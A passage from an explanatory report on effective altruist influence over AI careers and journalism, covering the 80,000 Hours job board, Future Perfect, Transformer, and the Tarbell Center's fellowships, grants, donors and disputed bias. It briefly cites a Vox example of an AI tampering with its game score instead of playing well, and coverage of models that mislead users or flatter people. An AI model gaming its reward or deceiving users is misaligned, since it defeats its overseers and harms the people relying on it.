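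David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows come from. This would be easy, and other sponsors of congressional fellows, such as TechCongress, could follow the same rule. Removing the fellows would be riskier. Zwetsloot argued that government needs its own technical experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and he hoped fellowships like his would eventually become unnecessary. Until Congress pays for those experts, an office that gives up its fellow may have to rely more on the companies.

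Some effective altruists saw the Politico story as an attack. In *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion, one commenter accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage but still thought there was a real issue to discuss. The commenter cited Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because doing so could reduce their influence with AI companies. If she is right, the shared funding narrows the field's political strategy as well as its research.

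Horizon now advertises well beyond elite universities. In 2026, the careers services of two public universities, Binghamton and Rutgers, invited students to apply for the fellowships starting in 2027. These invitations don't show whom Horizon will choose, though.

### Too many applicants

80,000 Hours has known for years that its advice can discourage people. The notes to its 2018 review list "Demoralising some readers" among the year's problems, near the complaint about reaching too few tier 1 applicants. Fixing one could make the other worse, because the more the website addresses the top fifth of applicants, the more the rest may conclude that it has nothing for them.

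The measure of success that 80,000 Hours used then could not capture this harm. It counted only people who reported changing their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how much good they thought it would add, and added up the points. The scale allowed negative scores for changes that reduced someone's impact, but a reader who spent a year applying for jobs, got none and gave up would not appear in the total.

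Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, has tried to explain why applicants complain of rejection when employers say they are short of talent. He told a frustrated applicant that many candidates have excellent credentials but lack the particular skills or the "high context" (familiarity with AI safety or effective altruism) that a role requires. He also said that a shortage of managers limits how many people organisations can take on.

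A reader compared recruiting for such organisations to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city, then runs out of jackfruit after 50 customers. Another reader thought Barnes had described ordinary hiring in a crowded market, where an employer with 300 good applicants will take the one who needs the least supervision over one who could be excellent after a few months. On this view, employers can demand so much context only because so many people apply. The second reader is probably right about junior jobs, but Barnes has a better case for senior ones, some of which stay empty for months despite all the applications.

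Part of the difference arises because each person applies for many jobs. Suppose each vacancy draws 300 applications and each person applies for 25 jobs. There are then only 12 people per job. The employer can be selective because it sees 300 applications, while an applicant has a one-in-12 chance of finding any job. Those odds are far better than one in 300, but most applicants still don't get a job.

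Some jobs are also never advertised. One commenter guessed that 30 to 50 percent of paid jobs in the movement never go through an open hiring round, and another put the figure above 80 percent for senior posts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. This saves a small organisation time, but it puts a laid-off civil servant at a disadvantage to someone who has spent two years making social contacts in Berkeley.

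Entry-level job labels can also mislead beginners. Barnes counted 287 biosecurity roles on the board in 2025, of which 44 were open to people at entry level. A job seeker replied that many junior roles ask for a master's degree or a PhD, or also accept senior candidates. She doubted that a young person without a PhD could compete for more than 5 or 10 of the entry-level positions open at any one time. The same board lists AI safety jobs, and beginners in that field can face the same problem.

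Training programmes are hard to enter too. Transformer reports that MATS is nearly as selective as Harvard, which admits about 4 percent of its applicants. Programmes seldom report what happens to the people they reject. Some will have lost only a free weekend by applying, but others may have turned down a job or moved to another city to improve their chances.

Barnes encourages job seekers to look beyond effective altruist organisations, because almost all high-impact jobs are elsewhere. He suggests government and start-ups, and calls earning to give the best option for many people. This is good advice, but another commenter, Siobhan Ball, pointed out that the job board is the obvious place for people to look when the movement has encouraged them to plan their careers around its ideas. 80,000 Hours could help by publishing, beside each type of job, roughly how many people apply and how much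 experience successful applicants have.

### If the forecasts are wrong

Someone who does get a job could still end up worse off if AI progress stalls or donors lose interest. The risk depends on what the person has learned. A security engineer or a machine learning researcher can move to an ordinary technology company, and a former congressional fellow will still know how laws get made. A person who has spent five years writing about alignment theory on LessWrong is in a weaker position, because they have few publications that an outside employer would recognise and their references come from a small circle of people who may also be looking for work.

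80,000 Hours has sometimes been cautious about this kind of work. By the end of 2018 it had raised its standard for recommending technical AI research, and fewer people switched into the field as a result. Students can protect themselves further by finishing their degrees and publishing where people outside the field will read their work. These precautions take time, so people who expect AGI very soon are the most likely to skip them and will have the least to fall back on if they are wrong.

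## What journalism has effective altruism inspired or paid for?

Effective altruism has influenced journalism through its ideas and its money, though not always both at once. Vox's Future Perfect took its choice of subjects from the movement but started with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity outside it. Effective altruist donors support other publications directly, including the magazine Asterisk and the newsletter Transformer. They also pay for reporters in mainstream newsrooms such as Time and CBS News through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received about $26 million, most of it from Coefficient Giving.

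### Future Perfect

The explanatory news site Vox launched a section called Future Perfect in October 2018, with the motto "Finding the best ways to do good". Vox co-founder Ezra Klein backed the idea. Dylan Matthews, a Vox writer who had given a kidney to a stranger two years earlier, led the section. Its first staff writer was Kelsey Piper, who had run Stanford's effective altruism club as a student.

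Future Perfect's writers started by asking how much a problem matters and how little attention it gets. Editors usually favour events that are new, surprising, close to home or connected with someone famous. A plane crash that kills 200 people leads the news. Malaria kills about 1,600 people a day but rarely does, because the toll is about the same every day. As in career advice, the case for choosing neglected problems is that extra work adds more where little has been done. The first clear article about a neglected danger may be the only one readers ever see, while the hundredth article about a president's latest remark adds almost nothing to what they know.

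This method leaves out whether anyone will read the story, which ordinary news judgement handles well, and an important article does no good without readers. The method also depends on moral views that readers may not share, since an editor who gives little weight to animals or future people would rank the subjects differently. But ordinary news judgement also rests on moral assumptions, since editors give far more space to a death in the reader's own country than to a death abroad.

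Piper said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in February 2019 that competition pushes reporters towards quick pieces on the politics of the day, which attract many clicks for a few hours' work. She said Future Perfect's grant from the Rockefeller Foundation let its writers spend longer on subjects outside the news cycle, and that the foundation gave them very little editorial direction.

She also answered people who doubted that articles about catastrophes make catastrophes less likely. Someone who decides to work on AI safety has to explain it to family and friends. If they have read about the subject, they may see it as important work they don't know much about rather than a strange Silicon Valley cause. Journalism could then make a career in AI safety easier to choose even if no reader changed jobs because of an article. The idea is plausible but would be very hard to test, since the people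 affected might never have read Future Perfect.

The section's best-known early article on AI, Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, came out in December 2018. It answered basic questions about the argument Bostrom had made for a more academic audience. In one of her examples, an AI system is given the task of getting a high score in a game. If it can tamper with the score, it may do that instead of playing well, and a far more capable system that behaved the same way could do serious damage. The article wasn't tied to a news event, which is unusual for a news site.

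Some of the coverage did follow the news. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it initially declined to release in full for fear of misuse. Piper covered it the same day and included some of the model's writing in her story. In May 2024 she reported on the exit agreements that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign. That was conventional investigative reporting, based on documents and sources. Future Perfect's priorities explain why Vox had a reporter who had followed AI companies for more than five years, but any newspaper would have considered the story news.

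Vox has added other funders since the launch. One, in 2022, was a foundation belonging to Bankman-Fried. Another is the BEMC Foundation, whose main donor, James McClave, invested early in Anthropic. Vox discloses that connection in articles about Anthropic and says that donors have no influence on what it publishes, a rule journalists call an editorial firewall.

Klein left Vox for The New York Times in 2020. In 2025, Piper moved to The Argument, a new centre-left publication on politics and policy.

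### Publications that the donors support

The Argument has also received effective altruist money, though not for AI coverage. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Coefficient Giving gave it $1 million in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Argument has published articles about AI, including one on the right to sue AI companies. A grant for a publication's general support, or for its work on another subject, can therefore help pay for AI coverage that the donor did not request.

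Asterisk is much closer to the movement. It is a quarterly magazine, free to read online, that Clara Collier has edited since its first issue in November 2022. It began as a project of Effective Ventures, the charity that 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism were also legally part of at the time. Coefficient Giving has funded it. The magazine introduced itself as a place for ideas from in and around effective altruism, and its long articles often explain how a researcher or forecaster reached a conclusion.

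Most of Asterisk's writers are specialists or essayists, and few of the articles break news. A 2023 issue about AI included a debate between two economics researchers, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, over whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. The magazine has also published criticism of the movement's more alarming claims. In 2025 it ran Collier's own critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that AI in Context was turning into a film.

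Transformer is a newsletter about the power and politics of advanced AI. Its founder, Shakeel Hashim, was previously a news editor at The Economist and then head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The newsletter is now a project of the Tarbell Center, which gives it editorial independence. It relaunched in September 2025 and has since grown to more than 11,000 subscribers, with a newsroom of four. Its team hoped to reach 20,000 subscribers by the end of the year.

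Even 20,000 subscribers would be a small audience compared with a national news site's or the 80,000 Hours newsletter's. But Transformer is aimed at people who make decisions about AI, and its growth has been especially strong in Washington. An article that a few dozen congressional aides read before a vote could matter more than one that a million people skim. How many readers Transformer has in such positions can't be determined from the subscriber count alone.

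### The Tarbell Fellowship

The Tarbell Center is named after Ida Tarbell, the reporter whose investigation of Standard Oil helped bring about the company's break-up in 1911. Its main programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, began at a career organisation. *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the fellowship as a project of Training for Good, "an impact-focused career organisation" that also ran a fellowship in European technology policy. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities along effective altruist lines, launched Training for Good in 2021.

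The fellowship was at first mainly for people with up to five years' experience in journalism. It now also takes experienced reporters and experts in other subjects who want to cover AI. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page sets out the process for the 2027–28 class:

| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Applications | 28 September to 22 November 2026 |
| Work test | December 2026 to January 2027 |
| Interview with the Center | January to February 2027 |
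| Interviews with newsrooms | February to March 2027 |
| Selection | Late March 2027 |
| Remote course | 7 June to 6 August 2027 |
| Week-long summit | 16 to 20 August 2027 (provisional) |
| Work in a newsroom | September 2027 to May 2028 |

Applicants must first pass the Center's work test and interview. Those who pass then meet editors, and each newsroom chooses its reporter from this group.

The training lasts about three months, including the summit. Fellows, who may be scientists or reporters, study AI and the basics of journalism full-time, attend guest lectures and submit work for grading. They then spend nine months as full members of a newsroom, and some stay for a second year. Past hosts include Time, CBS News, MIT Technology Review and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The current partners are in seven cities in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong. The Center seldom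 sponsors visas, so most applicants must already have permission to work in one of those places.

The Center pays fellows salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, get $115,000 to $135,000. An earlier advertisement listed salaries of $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows with five years' experience. The Center has thus raised the top salary for regular fellows by half, which should help it attract people who already have good jobs.

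The programme also grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, the Washington Examiner reports. At current rates, 16 ordinary fellows would cost between $1.2 million and $1.9 million a year in salaries alone.

Fellows, whom the Center describes as "fully embedded", write for their newsroom's editors and keep control of their reporting. Cillian Crosson, who runs the Center, says it has one firewall between itself and donors and another between itself and the newsrooms. He means that a donor can't ask the Center for a story, and the Center can't ask Time for one. But the Center still chooses the subject. A newsroom that takes a fellow gets a reporter who covers AI, even if its editors would have preferred one who covers schools or hospitals.

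The Tarbell Fellowship can affect a newsroom's coverage without the newsroom following anyone's instructions. In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, its call for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Tarbell Center wrote that journalists can lead the public debate on AI, "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", and hold leading AI companies to account. Its ideal applicants were "thinking deeply" about the implications of AI that could transform society. Experience in AI governance or technical research was an advantage but not a requirement.

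Some newsrooms would probably not have paid for a reporter to cover AI themselves. NBC News announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow had started. An employer cutting staff is unlikely to create a new job covering AI, though it might have moved an existing reporter to the subject. A larger and richer newsroom may have hired someone anyway and used the fellowship to save a salary.

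The fellows might also have become AI reporters without help. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, includes short reviews by people who have assessed the Center. Zvi Mowshowitz knew of at least one fellow who had gone on to do good work, but he wasn't sure people who want to report on AI need a fellowship, since technology coverage was growing every day. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research was more enthusiastic and recommended a $10,000 donation. Several fellows had interviewed him, and he found they had usually read the research first, made fewer mistakes than other reporters and asked critical questions. Hobbhahn runs an AI safety organisation that the fellows write about, so his praise is good evidence that they understand the research but weaker evidence that they are tough enough on people like him.

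### Grants for single stories

The Center also pays for individual projects. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* describes a round of grants from $1,000 to $20,000 that closed in July 2026. Freelancers and staff journalists anywhere in the world could propose projects in writing or another format. They didn't need an outlet in advance, although the Center preferred projects meant for established and influential publications.

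The grant round covered six subjects: the conduct of frontier AI companies, AI policy and politics, explanatory articles, the use of AI by governments and armies, AI's effects on jobs, and developments in China. Several of these would interest editors unfamiliar with existential risk. A freelancer could win a grant for a story about warehouse workers or military targeting without mentioning AGI.

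A freelancer may be unable to report a story without such a grant. An investigation may take months and require travel and legal advice, while the fee for the finished article may cover only a few weeks' work. The Center assesses the proposal before the work begins, and an editor elsewhere later decides whether to publish the result, so a journalist can receive a grant and still find no one to run the story.

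### The $10 million pledge

In October 2026 the Center announced much larger grants for whole organisations. Tani (2026) first reported the grants for the news site Semafor in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, and described the Center as "close to the AI safety movement". The next day, Roush (2026) published the Center's announcement in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. The Center promises at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The money can pay for a reporting team or an investigative unit at an existing outlet, or for a new publication or series. Applications close on 11 December.

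The priorities overlap with those for single stories but add lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, and AI's potential to transform society. As with the fellowship, recipients make all editorial decisions.

*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives more details, but they are less certain because an AI system drafted the article as a summary of Semafor's story and Abu-Fadel then edited it. The new grants will normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few may reach several million. The Center had given about $400,000 in the previous four years. That figure presumably refers to the grants for single stories. It can't include the fellows' salaries, because 16 people on $60,000 each would cost more than twice as much.

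The Center may have been giving journalists about $100,000 a year in grants. It now has about 15 months to give away $10 million, or about $8 million a year, which is about 80 times the earlier rate. The first two grants total $730,000. Spending the rest would take at least 19 more grants at the normal maximum of $500,000. The Center will need to find many newsrooms with good plans for covering AI, and some newsrooms may design their plans to suit the grants.

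### "Machine Gods" and NPR

The largest grant so far, $480,000, went to "Machine Gods", a video podcast by Kevin Roose, a former technology columnist at The New York Times, and Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer. The two previously hosted the Times podcast Hard Fork. NPR, the American public radio network, distributes the new show twice a week. When NPR (2026) announced the partnership on 16 September, Roose said that most coverage of AI was "either cheerleading or doomsaying" and that he and Newton wanted to explain what was actually happening.

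Roose and Newton own *Machine Gods*, although press accounts called it NPR's podcast. NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, explains in NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026) that the hosts produce the show independently, while NPR licenses it and sells the sponsorships. NPR's editors review an episode only if an excerpt will run on one of the network's radio news programmes, though they will also review the radio version that starts in 2027. For now, the people who receive the Center's grant make the editorial decisions, and no editor at NPR can overrule them.

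80,000 Hours is one of the show's sponsors, and the hosts read the sponsors' advertisements aloud. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both 80,000 Hours and the Tarbell Center, so it probably helps fund the show through both the advertising and the Center's grant. It may not have planned this, because the two organisations make their own spending decisions. McBride discusses the sponsors and Newton's engagement to an Anthropic employee, which the hosts disclose. She doesn't mention the grant, although the Center had announced it six weeks earlier.

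"Machine Gods" would probably exist without the grant. NPR announced the show almost three weeks before the Center announced the money, though the hosts may already have known the grant was coming. Both hosts are well known and they have a national distributor, so they could have found other support. The grant could still have paid for things that sponsors wouldn't, such as more reporting or a bigger staff. If it covers one year of two episodes a week, it comes to about $4,600 an episode.

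The second grant, of $250,000, went to NPR itself, to help a team that reports on power and influence expand its coverage of how AI affects politics. NPR's own editors oversee the team. This grant is smaller but may affect coverage more per dollar, because the reporting will reach news listeners with no special interest in AI and because Congress withdrew federal money from public broadcasting in 2025.

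### Who funds the Tarbell Center

The Center publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, according to Abu-Fadel. Manifund's database, which relies on public records, lists 17 grants from 11 donors between 2022 and September 2026:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
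| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | 0.2% |
| Total | $25,993,457 | |

The four largest donors all also fund AI safety or the effective altruism movement. Smaller donors include Hobbhahn and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. Tallinn's latest grant was $807,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names several donors missing from this list, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, the Casey & Family Foundation and the Newman Family Charitable Fund, but gives no amounts. Their gifts would lower Coefficient Giving's share a little. To bring it down to 80 percent, they would have to total almost $2.9 million, more than Tallinn has given.

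A press account in August 2026 gave a much smaller figure for Coefficient Giving, $4.7 million. That figure comes from three grants in the older records. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* lists $999,000 in September 2023 for the fellowship and Training for Good's general costs, and two further grants to the Center bring the total to $4.703 million. If Manifund has counted the same three grants, the other two in its list must come to about $18.4 million.

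Those two grants were probably made, or at least made public, too late for the August account to include them. In that case, both figures could have been right when they appeared, and Coefficient Giving's support for the Center would have recently grown to almost five times what it had been, enough to cover the whole $10 million pledge with $8 million left over.

Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, originally listed the 2023 grant as $575,000. The larger sum comes from an update in February 2025. Both figures refer to the same grant, so adding them together counts it twice.

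Coefficient Giving made the grant from its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", the same kind of capacity building that funds student groups and career advice. It therefore supported the fellowship, at least in 2023, to bring people into the field as well as to get stories written, though a newsroom that takes a fellow may see her only as a reporter with an unusually generous sponsor.

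The Center has tried to reduce its dependence on this donor, but Marcus Abramovitch, a supporter who gave $7,500, wrote on Manifund that he disliked its efforts to raise money from people other than Coefficient Giving. He thought charities in the movement should not compete for the same small donors. His advice is reasonable for a charity that only wants to keep its costs down, but an organisation that pays for journalism has another reason to look for other donors. An editor deciding whether to accept a fellow will want to know how much funding the organisation would lose if one donor left.

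## Does the money bias the coverage?

Effective altruist money very probably leads newsrooms to publish some AI stories they would otherwise have missed, but no public evidence shows that a donor or the Tarbell Center has dictated a story. Most critics argue instead that the money affects coverage by determining who becomes an AI reporter. Nobody has compared what Tarbell fellows write with what their colleagues write, so the size of any slant is unknown.

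### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit with Elon Musk, who had challenged its plan to restructure. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI’s Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*, six of the groups had no part in the case, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. OpenAI asked for information about their donors and for every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company was examining whether its newer critics had coordinated with Musk and who was funding their campaigns. Futurism reports that Tyler Johnston, who founded one of the groups, later said OpenAI had also asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor he had spoken to.

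The author of the NBC story was a Tarbell fellow who had recently joined the newsroom. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had also given money to the Tarbell Center. NBC then added a note to the article disclosing the connection. (Tani's account, from early December, places the NBC story both in "last month" and in October. Futurism also gives October.)

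OpenAI was right about the disclosure. The Future of Life Institute was a subject of the story and, indirectly, one of the reporter's backers, and readers could not have known this from the original version. But the sum was small. The institute's $150,000 is about 0.6 percent of the grants to the Center that Manifund lists, or roughly 2 percent without the most recent large grants. If the Center had spread every donor's money evenly, the institute would have paid about $1,500 of a $70,000 salary.

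The complaint also did not dispute the reporting. Reporters had seen the subpoenas, several recipients had described them, and Kwon had defended them in public. The story would have been just as accurate if NBC had paid the whole salary. Cillian Crosson, who runs the Center, called it "telling" that OpenAI had challenged the funding and ignored the findings. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

A story can be accurate even if the choice to cover it was biased. A single article can't show whether the fellow would have pursued the story as eagerly if a nonprofit with the same donors had been the one using lawyers against its critics.

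### Influence without instructions

Critics argue that donors can bias coverage without giving orders. In their account, a donor who fears AI gives money to the Center, which picks people who take the subject seriously. A newsroom short of money accepts one of them because she costs it little or nothing. She proposes stories about what she knows best, and her editors, who know less about AI, approve many of them. The newsroom then publishes more about the dangers of AI than it would have with a reporter it chose itself, even though everyone has followed the rules.

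The Center says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". It also advertises well outside the movement. Tarbell Center's *Tarbell Fellow* (2025), a notice on the job board of the National Association of Black Journalists, had more than 55,000 views. But the Center also recruits on the Effective Altruism Forum, and even a neutral selection process passes on any slant the applicants already have. Suppose, using invented figures, that 15 percent of young technology reporters think AI could cause human extinction, but 40 percent of the Center's applicants do. If the Center ignores this belief when it chooses fellows, a class of 16 will have about six who hold it, compared with about two in a random group of 16 young technology reporters.

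Some people are also less likely to apply. The Tarbell Center says it aims to ensure that any transition to more advanced AI happens "in the light of public awareness and debate". That is a reasonable aim, but a reporter who thinks AI is mostly hype may not want to spend a year covering that transition.

The grants for single stories can have a similar effect. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, takes its title from the average amount the Center pays per article it supports. At that rate, the roughly $400,000 the Center had given in such grants over four years would have funded about 50 articles. A grant of that size gives a freelancer a good reason to propose investigating AI instead of housing or schools.

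The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles for signs of slant. AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. They had written about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, threats to sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models, the energy use of data centres, and models that pursue their own ends while misleading users. Only the last is a distinctively effective altruist worry. Several of the others are close to the present-day harms that critics such as Timnit Gebru accuse the movement of neglecting. Judging by this list, fellows often write critically about AI, but many technology reporters with no link to the movement cover the same subjects.

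The review's lack of a comparison group is a serious weakness. Chatbots and AI regulation were large stories in 2025, and reporters paid by anyone else would have covered them too. The Examiner adds that negative headlines attract more readers than positive ones. If so, editors have a commercial reason to want critical stories regardless of who pays the reporter, which makes it harder to blame the donors. Some of the coverage was favourable. In October the fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese technology firm had made its research more efficient with AI, then a few days later covered a study suggesting that flattery from AI models could harm people's mental health.

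Tani, who edits Semafor's media coverage, made a more modest criticism. He thinks fellows have produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", but that editors should hesitate to take reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with an ideological view of the subject, at a time when few people trust the press. This argument would hold even if every article were fair, because readers may distrust a fair article once they learn who paid for it. (Semafor had itself briefly taken a Tarbell fellow in 2025, and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.)

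### The Anthropic connection

In 2026 the critics focused more on a possible financial motive. Briceno (2026) wrote in the Fox News article *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* that donors with ties to Anthropic were paying for AI reporters. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) extended the charge to other organisations that warn about AI. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, has invested in Anthropic, so he could gain if reporters damaged OpenAI or if their stories led to regulations that Anthropic could afford more easily than its smaller rivals.

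The conflict of interest is real, and an article about Anthropic by a fellow should mention it. But financial gain is a poor explanation for why Moskovitz funds this journalism. He has promised any returns to philanthropy, and he signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI. Someone who believes that warning has reason enough to fund reporting on AI. Tani also found that some fellows had written stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the funding is meant to help Anthropic.

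Even if Moskovitz isn't motivated by greed, he could still influence the coverage. A donor who sincerely fears every frontier AI company might be happy with critical stories about all of them.

The Dossier also complains that Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party. This helps explain why conservative outlets have taken such an interest in the Center. Some people with a stake in the dispute may also have encouraged them. Tani noted that the Examiner's critical article appeared around the time he began asking about the fellowship.

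### What the firewalls can stop

The Center's main defence is that editorial firewalls separate it from its donors and from the newsrooms. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows, although none would discuss it on the record. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said that the grantmaker has no part in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four fellows, though nothing suggests that this connection is improper.

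If everyone keeps to these rules, no donor can order, change or block a story. The rules don't cover the choice of fellows, because the Center makes its shortlist before any newsroom is involved. They also can't stop people from guessing what a funder would like. A fellow may hope for a second year, and a newsroom with one of the new $500,000 grants may hope for another. Coefficient Giving could decline to renew a grant without ever complaining about an article, and everyone who depends on its money knows this.

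It would help if donors made longer grants that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the coverage. It would also help if newsrooms advertised the fellows' jobs themselves and chose from all applicants, with the Center only paying. This second change would give the Center somewhat less control over quality, since it now tests what applicants know about AI before editors meet them.

Transformer, the newsletter that the Center publishes, needs stricter rules because it is closer to the funders. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that funders neither choose stories nor see them in advance, and that any article that reports on a funder or interviews its staff will disclose the relationship. Reporters may not own shares in companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Sources get no right to approve their quotations, unlike guests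 on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, who in 2021 could delete whole answers. (The page gives 8 September 2025 as the date of its last update, yet it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the grantmaker adopted that November.)

Transformer's disclosure rules don't cover friendships, and in a field as small as AI safety, a reporter may be friends with many of the people she writes about. Most newspapers don't disclose friendships either, but their reporters usually cover larger fields.

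Transformer also openly states its view that there is a real chance AI will soon transform society and could pose large-scale risks, and it covers AI "through that lens". This lets readers allow for the slant. The newsletter has still criticised its own side, as in its article on the insularity of AI safety researchers. Fellows in a general newsroom publish under the name of an outlet that has made no such statement, so their readers have less information for judging whether the coverage is slanted.

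### What readers are told

A reader might want to know that the Center pays the reporter, that a particular donor funds the Center, and that the donor has an interest in the story. An outlet can disclose the first fact and leave out the other two.

NBC's omission is the best-documented failure, because NBC corrected it. Briceno's report also accuses Time and The Verge of not disclosing that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor funds their AI reporters. The seriousness of such an omission depends on the article. For a story about AI in schools, a line in the reporter's biography naming the fellowship would be enough. A story about Anthropic, OpenAI or an AI safety group should name the relevant donor in the text, since few readers will open a biography and then look up who funds the Center. A fair count of failures would have to check each article and biography as they stood on the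 day of publication, because outlets can add a disclosure later, as NBC did.

The Dossier, though hostile, provides some evidence of disclosure, because it describes stories that end with a line saying the Tarbell Center supported them with a grant. It objects that readers have never heard of the Center and scroll past the line, which is probably true of most readers. A determined reader can trace the money through the Center's public list of donors, but this takes two steps. A better line would name the main donor and say that he has invested in Anthropic.

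A small publication can disclose its funding well. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, the owner of the newsletter Understanding AI told paying subscribers that the Center had supported one of his reporters, Kai Williams, until the previous Friday, and that their subscriptions would now pay Williams's salary.

Disclosure matters partly because many people already suspect that money influences the news. In a 2025 survey, 55 percent of Americans said that corporations and financial interests influence news organisations a great deal. Pew's *Forbes fires top editor over secret payment* cites that figure in its report on an editor who lost his job for not disclosing $6 million he received from the founder of a company that did business with the magazine. The Center's grants are nothing like a secret payment to an editor, but a reader who discovers an undisclosed funder may not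 care about the difference. Poynter, an American journalism institute, has published guidelines to help journalism funders manage such conflicts, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

### Other donors with a stake

OpenAI gives money to journalism too. In 2023 it promised $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, plus up to $5 million in credits for its software. The next year it joined Microsoft in funding a programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* reports that the Standard received $150,000 from Lenfest, partly to build an AI-powered app, and joined ten other news organisations in the programme, including ProPublica and The Seattle Times.

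AI companies also pay publishers for the use of their articles. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* puts the deal with Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, at roughly $13 million a year for three years. It argues that such deals make newsrooms financially dependent on an industry they are supposed to scrutinise.

| Who pays | Their interest | What the money buys | Amount |
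|---|---|---|---|
| Donors to the Tarbell Center | Most fear catastrophic AI, and the largest has a tie to Anthropic | Reporters and reporting on AI | About $26 million since 2022 |
| OpenAI, through the American Journalism Project | Sells AI | Help for local news and trials of AI tools | $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, through the Lenfest Institute | Sell AI | AI tools and people to build them | Up to $10 million, half of it in credits |
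| OpenAI, to Axel Springer | Sells AI and needs text | Use of articles | About $13 million a year |
| Outrider Foundation | Opposes nuclear weapons | A journalism fellowship | $170,000 in 2025 |

The Center funds coverage most directly, since it pays the reporters who write the stories. OpenAI pays for software or for articles that already exist, and none of its grants in the table pays a reporter to cover AI. Its licensing deals may still matter more to a publisher. An outlet that lost a fellow would lose one reporter, while $13 million a year in licensing fees would pay for 130 reporters at $100,000 each. That sum is also more than the Center plans to give all newsrooms combined each year through its new grants.

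Some newsrooms have funding from both sides. Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, and Vox Media, which owns Vox and The Verge, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI later that month. Politico published its investigation of Coefficient Giving's network in Washington about two months before its owner, Axel Springer, announced a deal with OpenAI. Because both stories came before the deals, neither shows how a deal affects coverage. An outlet without a deal isn't necessarily neutral either. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission, so its financial interests conflict with theirs.

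The closest parallel to the Tarbell Fellowship is in nuclear reporting. In June 2026 CNN announced that Davis Winkie would cover national security and nuclear threats, with support from the Outrider Foundation. The Washington Free Beacon's *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat* objects that the foundation urges readers to campaign for nuclear disarmament. CNN answered, much as the Tarbell Center does, that it keeps full editorial control. The Center didn't invent this kind of funding, though that doesn't make it a good practice.

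The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* states that journalism that depends on philanthropy must protect its editorial independence, "both real and perceived". That's a good standard for everyone in the table. A critic who applies it to Moskovitz has to apply it to OpenAI too, and OpenAI's complaint to NBC would have been more persuasive if OpenAI didn't also fund newsrooms.

### Bankman-Fried's grants and Piper's interview

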